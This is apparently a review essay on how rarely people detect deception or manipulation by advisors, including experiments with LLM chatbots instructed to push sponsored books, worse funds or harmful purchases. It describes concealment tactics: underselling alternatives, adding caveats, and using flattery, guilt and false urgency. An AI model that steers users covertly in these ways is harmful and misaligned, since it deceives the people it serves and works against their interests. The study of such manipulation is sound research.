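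In the first study of *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, 265 people living in the UK said, on average, that they expected 37% of people to lie to them in any given interaction. This is far above the rate at which Clare's viewers mentioned honesty at all, but it can still fit Street's account. Because 37% is less than half, someone who believed it and had no other information would do best to guess "true" every time. The two accounts mostly make the same prediction about clients, which is that someone who thinks most advisors are honest and sees nothing odd about this one will believe the advice.

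### How people find out about real lies

Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students in 2002 to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. As Sánchez and colleagues summarise the results, students discovered most lies through other people, physical evidence, a conflict with what they already knew, or the liar's confession. They often found out hours, weeks or months after the lie. A meta-analysis of four such studies found that 82% of the clues people reported came from outside information of this kind, and 17% from the speaker's behaviour. One later study did not find this difference.

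People may remember dramatic discoveries more readily, so Sánchez and colleagues asked students in Salamanca to fill in an online survey over ten weeks, each time they thought they had detected a lie. Twenty-five students reported 67 lies. They discovered 61% of these with no earlier suspicion. For example, a man might see a photograph of his girlfriend at a party on the night she had said she was studying. Outside information supplied 83% of the clues to these discoveries, and physical evidence was the most common type.

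The students discovered the other 26 lies after becoming suspicious and trying to check. About a third of the methods they used relied on behaviour, but only four of the 19 they named as most useful did, while 14 sought outside information. The students discovered 43% of lies within ten minutes, which was sooner than in Park's study.

Overall, the students discovered about one lie every four weeks. Surveys suggest that people tell one or two lies a day on average, although a few prolific liars account for many of them. If the students heard lies at that average rate, they discovered only 2% to 3%. The estimate is crude because nobody knows how many lies the students heard, and nobody confirmed the ones they reported. But *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* also reports that, in studies of everyday life, people never discover most deceptions.

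A more basic limitation of diaries and recollections, which Levine discusses in the book *Duped*, is that people can't report lies they never discovered. Lies about checkable facts are therefore likely to be overrepresented, because evidence can expose them. Advice often contains few such lies. A broker who recommends the fund with the highest commission and says that it "suits your goals" has made no claim that evidence such as a photograph could contradict. Clients also lack some of the students' advantages. About four in five of the discovered lies came from people the students could easily see and talk to, such as friends, relatives and classmates, whereas a client may see a broker twice a year and know nobody else who uses that broker.

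### Swapped choices and machine-written messages

People also miss things unrelated to a speaker's honesty. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap what a person has chosen. In the best-known one, published by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in 2005, participants picked the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only a minority of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

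These participants had seen both faces moments earlier, so they had all the evidence they needed to notice the swap. But they had no reason to expect a trick, and the question presupposed that the photograph was the one they had chosen. An advisor who says "as you told me, growth matters most to you" also presupposes something about the client's choice, and the client may accept it even if it is wrong. However, choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often people would miss a swap in a more important choice, such as between two mortgages.

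*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports two more recent experiments, by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, with 647 and 654 American adults. In the first, participants read an email, such as a friend's thanks or a nanny's job application, and rated the sender on traits such as sincerity and trustworthiness. Those who knew that a chatbot had written the email rated the sender much lower than those who knew that the sender had written it. Participants who had no information about authorship rated the sender as highly as those who knew that the sender had written the email. The second experiment, seven months later, used text messages, a social media post and a dating profile, and had the same result.

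The design is useful because it detects suspicion without asking about it. Participants clearly cared whether a chatbot wrote the message, so if many had suspected one, their ratings should have dropped. It could still miss a suspicious minority, because if one reader in five had suspected a chatbot and marked the sender down as much as readers who knew, the group's average would have fallen by only a fifth of the full penalty. The emails were also hypothetical. Still, people who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than others, so knowing how easy a deception is doesn't seem to be enough to make people suspect it.

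### Is it reasonable to be so unsuspicious?

Levine thinks people are usually right to trust by default, because most statements are honest and conversation would hardly work if people stopped to assess each one. On this view, communicating efficiently is usually worth being fooled occasionally. Sánchez and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep up such questioning for ten weeks.

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people must have ways of filtering what they hear, by considering how reliable the source is and how well the message fits what they already believe. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them so often that listening would stop being worthwhile. The paper compares this vigilance to walking along a crowded street, where pedestrians are relaxed among strangers but notice at once if someone is about to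 walk into them.

Street cites studies in which children as young as four used good evidence about a claim when they were given it, instead of simply believing or disbelieving the claim. In other experiments, researchers made adults distrustful, and these adults quickly thought of things that conflicted with a speaker's message.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly describing different things. Clare's coders counted conscious thoughts about honesty, so they wouldn't necessarily have counted cases where a listener rejected an implausible claim as a mistake without wondering whether the speaker was lying. People may therefore check what they hear fairly often while rarely thinking about why the speaker said it.

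This kind of checking requires some knowledge of the subject, and people consult advisors mainly about subjects they don't know well. A patient can reject a friend's absurd claim about a restaurant they both visited last week, but knows little that would help them check a doctor's claim about drug doses. The patient could still judge how trustworthy the doctor is, but they would need to know about any hidden payment to do so.

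Levine's argument is also weaker for advice than for conversation in general. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* recommends trust where honesty is common and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where deception is widespread or especially damaging. Honesty is probably common in most kinds of advice, but being fooled about surgery or retirement savings often does serious harm. To follow the recommendation, people would have to become more suspicious as the possible harm grew, even when the advisor seemed honest. Clare's experiment gives no sign that they do, though its stakes were modest.

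## How do people weigh advice from someone with an interest in the outcome?

People can partly protect themselves from a manipulative advisor without suspecting anything, just by trusting their own opinion more than anyone else's. Psychologists measure this habit with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moves, as a fraction of the gap between the two estimates:

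weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a participant moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 160 and settles on 118 has moved 18 of a possible 60, which is a weight of 0.30.

### How much weight people give to advice

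*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. Individual studies typically report about 0.3. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually reduces the error, so a weight of 0.5 would be sensible in that case, but people tend to give advice less weight than this.

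*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions two explanations for why people discount advice: they stay too close to the number they started with, and they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* traces discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with low trust in the advice. People may also fear bad advice more than they value good advice.

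The description of the advisor made the most difference. Participants moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the advisor sounded like an expert. The accuracy of the advice had no separate effect, although only about a third of the results could be coded for it. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Clients therefore seem to rely most on advice that they would find hardest to check.

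*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning from Jack Soll and Richard Larrick that the mean weight people give to advice may combine quite different strategies. A mean of 0.30 could come from people who all move 30% of the way, or from a group in which 70% ignore the advice and 30% adopt it outright. In the second case, a manipulative advisor would fully control three clients in ten. Researchers also usually assign a weight of zero to anyone who moves away from the advice, which hides people who distrusted the advisor enough to do the opposite.

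### Why discounting everyone isn't detection

Suppose the true figure is 160 and an honest advisor says so. A client who starts at 100 and gives every advisor a weight of 0.30 ends at 118, which is 42 too low. Now suppose the true figure is 100 and a manipulative advisor says 160. The client again ends at 118, which is now 18 too high. Giving both advisors the same low weight limited the damage from the manipulative one but lost most of the honest one's help.

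A client who could detect manipulation would give more weight to advice from honest advisors than to advice from manipulative ones. Giving little weight to everyone's advice is more like being quick to suspect anyone.

An advisor can also easily cancel a uniform discount by exaggerating. To move this client from 100 to 130, the advisor can say 200, because the client moves 30% of the way toward the advice.

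### Telling clients about the conflict

Disclosing conflicts of interest is supposed to help clients discount advice from advisors who have a reason to mislead them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this by having people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an advisor who had better information. Estimators earned more for being accurate, but advisors with a conflict of interest earned more if the estimator guessed high. Estimators who knew about the conflict still didn't discount the advice enough, and advisors inflated their advice more when their conflict was disclosed than when it wasn't.

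Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire if the advisor responds by exaggerating more. Suppose disclosure halves the client's weight of advice from 0.30 to 0.15. Advice of 160 then moves the client's estimate from 100 to 109 instead of 118. But if the advisor raises the advice to 220, the estimate returns to 118, and any higher advice leaves the client worse off than without disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined two reasons why advisors give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, since advisors expect clients to discount what they say. The other is moral licensing, in which advisors feel freer to serve themselves once the client has been warned.

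Clients have trouble correcting for a conflict of interest because they would need to know how much it affected this particular advisor. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argues that most people associate conflicts of interest with deliberate corruption, although the resulting bias is more often unintentional. A client who decides that an advisor is a decent person may therefore make no correction. Many patients accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine that their own doctor is affected. People also have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. In one experiment Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, considered whether Attila the Hun was defeated before or after that year, and then estimated the date. People with higher phone numbers tended to give later dates, even though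 they knew the numbers were irrelevant.

Disclosure can lower trust without lowering compliance. Patients who believe that doctors accept gifts from drug companies trust doctors less, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. But Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learn of an advisor's interest can trust the advice less and still feel more pressure to follow it. Once both sides know that the advisor gains from a particular choice, refusing it looks like accusing the advisor or denying them a favour. The pressure eased when someone other than the advisor made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. A client who gives in to this pressure knows about the conflict of interest but follows the advice anyway. Chatbot users should feel less of this pressure, since they usually decide alone and have nobody to offend.

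Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. This seems a fair criticism of applying those results to medicine or finance. A patient who learns that a surgeon earns more from operating still doesn't know whether she needs the operation. But the criticism doesn't show that disclosure is useless. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, think that when disclosure helps, it more often changes the behaviour of the person disclosing than of the person advised. An opioid maker might not have paid for Practice Fusion's alert if the maker's name had to appear on it.

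### A bank's chatbot and two index funds

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports a test of disclosure with an AI advisor, run at the University of Bayreuth. Each investor decided how much of 100 currency units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

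For any given contribution, the same fund was better whatever the market did, because market movements multiplied both funds equally. Before those movements, someone investing 100 units per period kept (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each contribution with A and (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2 with B. Someone investing 45 units kept 39.1 with A and 37.8 with B. A was better for contributions up to 66 units, and B was better from 67. Each fund was lower on one of the two fees, so an advisor could argue for the worse fund using only true statements.

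Some investors received no advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. When asked neutrally, the model picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases. A third group talked to the same chatbot but were told that their bank provided it and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. In the remaining groups, investors talked to a human advisor who they knew could earn a commission. No investor learned which fund triggered the payment.

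| Advisor | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 34.4% | 87.2% | 0.73 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 35.2% | 90.0% | 0.90 |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 48.8% | 80.1% | 0.82 |
| Professional, interest disclosed | 38.4% | 82.2% | 0.63 |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut that share by 29 percentage points, and disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. In an experiment that Greubel and colleagues cite, explicitly labeling a shopping chatbot's suggestions as sponsored also did not significantly reduce its influence. However, the Bayreuth disclosure came together with the bank's name. Some investors may have thought that a bank's chatbot would know more about funds, which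 could have offset any suspicion.

The last column, which isn't in the paper, counts rejecting the advisor's fund as a flag. With the first chatbot, investors rejected 34.4% of bad recommendations and 12.8% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 0.73. Investors who ignored the advisor and chose as well as those with no advice would reject 63.7% of bad recommendations and 36.3% of good ones, for a d′ of 0.70. So the chatbot barely changed investors' ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but made them much more likely to accept either. The other d′ values are close enough to 0.70 that the differences may be due to chance.

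Being able to do the task didn't protect people from bad advice. Among investors who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when either chatbot promoted the worse one. But choosing the worse fund cost these investors only a few percent of their savings, so they had little reason to do the arithmetic.

Lay advisors were less persuasive than the chatbot, whichever fund they promoted. Professional financial advisors were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund, and the remaining difference could be chance, since only 200 investors talked to professionals. Humans and chatbots both based their arguments mostly on fees, and most investors sent very few messages to either. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbot's messages as more persuasive than the human advisors' (6.2 against 4.7 out of 9), but a model may favour prose like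 its own. We can't tell from the experiment whether disclosing their interest made the human advisors less persuasive, because no group had a human advisor whose interest was hidden.

### Experts whose clients never find out

The Bayreuth investors could have worked out the right answer with a calculator, but in many trades clients can't judge a service even after receiving it. A motorist whose car runs again, for example, doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Economists call such services credence goods and study them by sending trained customers to real experts.

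Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues found that taxi drivers in Athens took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took computers with a known fault to repair shops and found that the average bill rose by more than 80% when the shop heard that an insurer would pay. Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent auditors with invented portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers often recommended funds with higher fees, even when the auditor's portfolio was already cheap and well diversified. Greubel and colleagues also cite studies in which insurance agents and brokers sold products strictly worse than an available alternative when the worse products paid them more.

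The trained customers knew the right route or the right repair, so these studies measure how experts behave, not how often ordinary clients notice. Still, experts would probably not behave this way so readily if clients often caught them. Some advisors are also sincere. Another study that Greubel and colleagues cite found that advisors may invest their own money in the costly products they recommend, in which case their clients lose money even though the advisors aren't lying.

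### Lies that look like bad luck

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, found that competition between advisers can favour a dishonest one over an honest one, even when clients can compare them. In seven experiments with 802 people, clients bet on whether a lottery would come up black or white. In each of 20 rounds they hired one of two computer-controlled advisers, but saw both recommendations. Both advisers had the same evidence about the odds, and one always reported it truthfully. The other was truthful when hired, but when the client had hired its rival and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with moderate confidence.

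Kurvers and colleagues explain why this works with a simple model of the client. After each round, the client multiplies each adviser's influence by the square of the probability that adviser gave to the winning colour, then rescales the two influences to add up to 1. Suppose the honest adviser has an influence of 0.6 and the liar 0.4, and the evidence favours black by 55% to 45%. The honest adviser reports 55% black, and the liar reports 70% white.

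- If white wins, the liar's influence becomes (0.4 × 0.70²) / (0.4 × 0.70² + 0.6 × 0.45²) = 0.62, and the client switches to the liar.
- If black wins, it becomes (0.4 × 0.30²) / (0.4 × 0.30² + 0.6 × 0.55²) = 0.17.

The second adviser therefore wins the client 45% of the time by lying. An adviser whom the client is ignoring has little to lose by taking this gamble. If the second adviser had also reported 55% black, neither adviser's influence would have changed and the client would have stayed with the first one.

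Real clients behaved much as the model predicts. They were most likely to switch advisers after losing a bet on which the other adviser had said the opposite. Over the rounds they increasingly chose the liar, even though it was never more accurate than the other adviser. Pairs of clients who discussed each choice did the same. The effect was generally strongest when the evidence was weakest, although it wasn't significant in one of the seven experiments.

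No single false forecast could have exposed this adviser, because honest forecasts based on weak evidence are often wrong too. A client might have noticed that the adviser contradicted its rival only when the adviser itself hadn't been hired, but would have had to look for this pattern. The clients in these experiments lost little, since the liar told the truth once hired. An adviser who won clients this way and then misled them would do more harm, but the experiments didn't include one.

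### Does experience expose a bad advisor?

Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is misleading and that the client can check one in four. Then one in 80 is both misleading and checked, so the client finds the first verified case after 80 recommendations on average. By then, the client has received about four misleading ones. Half of clients would find a case within about 55 recommendations, but 37% would still have found none after 80. A chatbot user who gets five recommendations a day reaches 80 in 16 days, while a client who gets two recommendations a year from a broker needs 40 years.

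One verified mistake also isn't evidence of manipulation, because an honest advisor who is wrong 5% of the time would produce verified mistakes just as often. A run of mistakes in the advisor's favour would be better evidence. If half of an honest advisor's mistakes favour the advisor, five verified mistakes would all do so only about 3% of the time. But the client would need 400 recommendations on average to collect five, and would have to know what the advisor's interest is. Collecting them would take even longer if the advisor misled clients mainly about things they can't check.

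Bias in advice can be much easier to see in pooled records than in one client's experience. Cain's dissertation reports that stock analysts' "buy" recommendations outnumbered their "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade. A client who had asked about three stocks and heard "buy" each time couldn't see the imbalance that was visible across thousands of recommendations.

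People don't use feedback perfectly even when they get it every time. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. In the first experiment, participants saw the right answer after each of 54 trials with each adviser. They relied more on better advisers but still gave their own judgment too much weight, especially when the adviser was good. The errors persisted in the second experiment, even though the researchers told participants exactly how good they and the adviser were.

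Without feedback on whether advice was right, people have to judge an advisor by other signs, such as whether the advisor agrees with them when they feel sure. This is reasonable if the advisor and the client make independent mistakes, but *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) found that it distorts trust when their errors are correlated. An advisor who shares a client's misconceptions, or pretends to, will seem more reliable than one who corrects them.

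### An assistant that is always wrong

The clearest test of learning with chatbots is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). Participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. In the first two experiments, participants felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third, they had answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

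| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The figures are the shares of participants who adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. In the third experiment, the assistant was always wrong on the fifth question. Even after giving four wrong answers in a row, it persuaded nearly half of the participants to abandon a correct answer they were confident in.

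Feedback clearly helped, but the 61% is striking because the assistant was always wrong and each question had only two options, so participants could have found the right answer by choosing the one it argued against. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched answers by chance on the questions they were unsure about, so the assistant still had influence after four exposed errors. A one-sentence hint that gave an answer with no argument was much less persuasive than a conversation. In the third experiment, with feedback, participants accepted only 6% of these hints from the always-wrong assistant on the fifth question.

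Participants who got feedback in the first experiment noticed when the assistant was unreliable. On a seven-point scale, they rated how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 when it was always wrong and 3.0 when it was always right. But they couldn't tell whether it had made errors or been instructed to mislead them. For the always-wrong assistant, they rated the likelihood of errors at 5.7 and of instructions to mislead at 5.9. For the half-right assistant, both ratings were 4.9. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. Four wrong answers in a row should have been a clue, because an assistant that was guessing would get all four wrong only one time in 16. The errors could still have been unintentional, especially as the researchers had picked questions that many people get wrong.

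A real manipulative advisor would be much harder to catch than the always-wrong assistant. If one recommendation in 20 is misleading, there is an 81% chance that the client will see a perfect record over the first four. In the first experiment, assistants that argued for a false answer after a perfect record succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that had been right half the time. These groups had only 24 and 21 people, but the result suggests that good advice makes a later lie more effective.

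People also began by trusting the AI. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisors in 65%. The difference was already there in the first conversation, before either advisor had a record. After that, an advisor's record affected trust more when the advisor was an AI. On the last question, participants followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

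### When people don't follow the advice

These rates don't apply to every decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) asked people to decide how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People gave an average of £25.8 after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.3 after discussing it with another person, and £30.4 without advice. None of the differences was significant, although the study couldn't rule out an effect of a few pounds. Participants still rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, so how convincing people find an advisor is a poor guide to whether the advice changed people's decisions.

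Neither kind of advisor had anything to gain or a particular amount to promote, so this isn't evidence that people resist manipulation. When asked directly how to divide the money, the model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.7 on average, about the same as the human advisors. It seems to have adapted to what participants already wanted. Donors also know their own preferences, whereas the Bayreuth investors were looking for a right answer that they couldn't easily see.

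Advice can change how people act on a moral question when it gives them an excuse to do something profitable. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. Advice to lie increased lying, but advice to be honest didn't reduce it. It made no difference whether a person or an AI had written the advice, or whether participants knew which. Some participants may have seen what the advice was encouraging and welcomed the excuse.

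In the donation experiment, participants who felt that the advisor agreed with them tended to rate it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both human and AI advisors. The AI endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. An advisor with something to sell could avoid suspicion by agreeing with the client about everything except the choice that earns the advisor money.

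## Do people notice when an AI advisor steers them?

Most experiments with AI advisors measure whether people follow bad advice, and a smaller number also record what people noticed. In the experiments that report both, the AI changed the choices of far more people than became suspicious of it. However, some of the published "detection" figures don't measure whether people noticed the steering.

### Secretly sponsored books

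In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) showed 2,012 American e-book readers books from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles and asked each reader to pick one to receive afterwards. One in five of the books each reader saw was sponsored. The researchers chose these at random, so on average they were no better or worse than the others, and an uninfluenced reader would pick one about 20% of the time.

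Some readers used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot came in four versions:

- The neutral version showed sponsored books first but described every book in its original catalog wording.
- The persuasive version had instructions to talk readers into the sponsored books, which readers didn't know about.
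- The concealing version had instructions to persuade readers without letting them notice.
- The labelled version persuaded readers who had received a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.

Afterwards, readers answered a survey about whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured.

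| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | "Detection accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Concealing chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change what people chose. The share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

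Of the readers who used the persuasive chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported any bias, so at least 38.9% chose a sponsored book without reporting bias. Persuasion doesn't explain all of those choices, since 26.8% of people who used the neutral chatbot also chose a sponsored book.

The experiment had no chatbot that treated all books alike, but the neutral version comes close. If we take its 10.7% as the false-alarm rate, sensitivity to the persuasive chatbot is:

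d′ = z(0.223) − z(0.107) = −0.76 − (−1.24) = 0.48

For the concealing chatbot, d′ is only 0.19, about the same as the 0.20 for judges trying to tell lies from truths. The difference between the 14.6% hit rate and the 10.7% false-alarm rate could easily be chance. The false-alarm rate may be slightly too high, because the neutral chatbot put sponsored books first and a few readers may have spotted that. But the readers who complained about the neutral chatbot mostly suspected the wrong books, since on average only 37.6% of the books they named were sponsored.

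Fewer readers would probably have raised the subject without the survey question to prompt them. But Salvi and colleagues also asked readers not to look the books up online, which ruled out the kind of outside information that exposes most lies in everyday life. Readers also had little reason to be suspicious, because the sponsored novels were chosen at random and were about as likely to be enjoyable as any others.

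### What the accuracy figures measure

The paper's abstract gives a detection accuracy below 10% for the concealing chatbot, which is easy to mistake for the share of people who caught it. The figure is an average score for naming books. A reader who named four books, three of them sponsored, scored 75%, and a reader who reported no bias scored zero. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of readers reported bias and their average score was 80.1%. Multiplying the two gives the published figure:

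0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

The share of readers who correctly named at least one sponsored book must therefore be between 17.9%, if all of them scored 100%, and 22.3%, if everyone who reported bias got at least one right. The same reasoning gives 9.5% to 14.6% for the concealing chatbot and 35.1% to 39.9% for the labelled one. The paper's discussion treats the scores as shares of participants, which slightly understates how many people correctly named a sponsored book.

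Most readers failed to notice that anything was wrong, but those who did notice the persuasive chatbot's bias usually knew which books it was pushing. Even with the concealing chatbot, 68% of the books they named as favoured were sponsored. The survey didn't ask why the chatbot favoured those books, which is harder to work out than which ones it favoured.

### Labels raised suspicion more than they changed choices

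People who used the labelled chatbot reported bias far more often than those who used the unlabelled persuasive one (39.9% against 22.3%), but they chose sponsored books almost as often. The 5.7-point difference in choices wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with the label changing sponsored choices by anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise.

In this group, 60% reported no bias, even though the researchers had told all of them that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that promotion they had been warned about didn't count as bias, in which case the survey missed some of what they noticed.

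Learning which books were sponsored put some readers off their choice, but most still kept it. After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. Of the roughly 152 readers in the persuasive chatbot group who had kept their book, 26 now took the dollar, compared with 10 of about 133 in the search group.

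Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, along with the fact that persuaded readers kept their books as often as anyone else. But it is weak evidence that readers would have made the same choice without the steering, because the alternative was a dollar, not another book. About two-thirds of all readers had preferred the dollar in the first place.

### How a chatbot hides its intent

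The researchers had three language models label the sales tactics in the transcripts, and counted a tactic only when all three agreed. The persuasive chatbot used glowing language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books, and was 65 points more likely to connect a sponsored book to the reader's tastes. It attached caveats to unsponsored books 55 points more often, and was 42 points more likely to describe them flatly, without offering a reason to read them. The chatbot rarely gave demonstrably false praise.

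The concealing chatbot still praised sponsored books but toned down the rest. The gap for personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33, and for flat descriptions from 42 to 8.

Flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and caveats about them predicted readers' choices better than any form of praise did. The chatbot adapted its tactics to each reader, so this is only a correlation. But it suggests why so few people noticed the steering. Readers can see when praise is excessive, though they would have to know a book already to realise that the chatbot had undersold it.

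The concealing chatbot seems to have escaped notice largely by persuading less. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised sponsored choices by 34 points and reports of bias by 12, while the concealing one raised sponsored choices by 14 points and reports of bias by 4. Both gained roughly three sponsored choices for each additional reader who reported bias, though the 4-point rise is too uncertain for an exact comparison. These chatbots were following a short written instruction. A company that trained a model on millions of sales conversations might find ways to persuade people while arousing less suspicion.

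Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers and tested it with 179 people. Some participants used a version without advertisements, while others saw advertisements with or without a disclosure. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements. They preferred the answers with hidden ones, possibly because an answer that names a particular product seems more helpful than one that describes a type of product. The groups were small, so the experiment is better evidence that people often miss hidden advertisements than of how often they do.

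### Manipulative agents and a neutral one

Sabour and colleagues compared manipulative agents with one instructed to serve the user's interests. Each of their 233 participants considered three hypothetical decisions. Some considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), while others considered emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

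Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be clearly best. For purchases, the three bad options were a suspiciously cheap product with few or no reviews, a product that exceeded the user's budget, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. For emotional problems, they were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve anything, and blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

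The manipulative agents earned 100 points for moving the participant to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. One of them also had a list of tactics, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency. All the agents, including the neutral one, had the participant's scores on a short personality test.

| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
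|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Called the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
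| Called the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

All rates are shares of people except the switching rates, which are shares of decisions. The figures shown here for harmful purchases match the paper's results section and supplementary tables, but its abstract gives slightly different ones (35.8% and 62.3% for the first two agents).

The neutral group makes it possible to estimate how much harm the manipulation caused. People with a manipulative agent switched to a harmful purchase in 61% of decisions, but people in the neutral group, whose agent was trying to help, still did so in 28%, partly because the measure includes switching from one bad option to another. The manipulation therefore accounts for about 33 percentage points.

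Some people who talked to the manipulative agents remarked, unprompted, that the agent might have ulterior motives. None of the 40 people who discussed purchases with the neutral agent did, so the remarks reflect something in the manipulative agents' conversations rather than a general wariness of AI.

For purchases, d′ is 1.17 with the plain manipulative agent and 1.71 with the one that has tactics, after adding half a flag to each count, as is standard when a rate is zero. These values are high, but they depend on a false-alarm rate that can't be estimated precisely from 40 people. If the true rate were 7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in a sample that size, and d′ would fall to about 0.4 and 0.9. The agents also pushed products with visible faults, such as having no reviews, so some participants may have inferred a bad motive from the bad advice.

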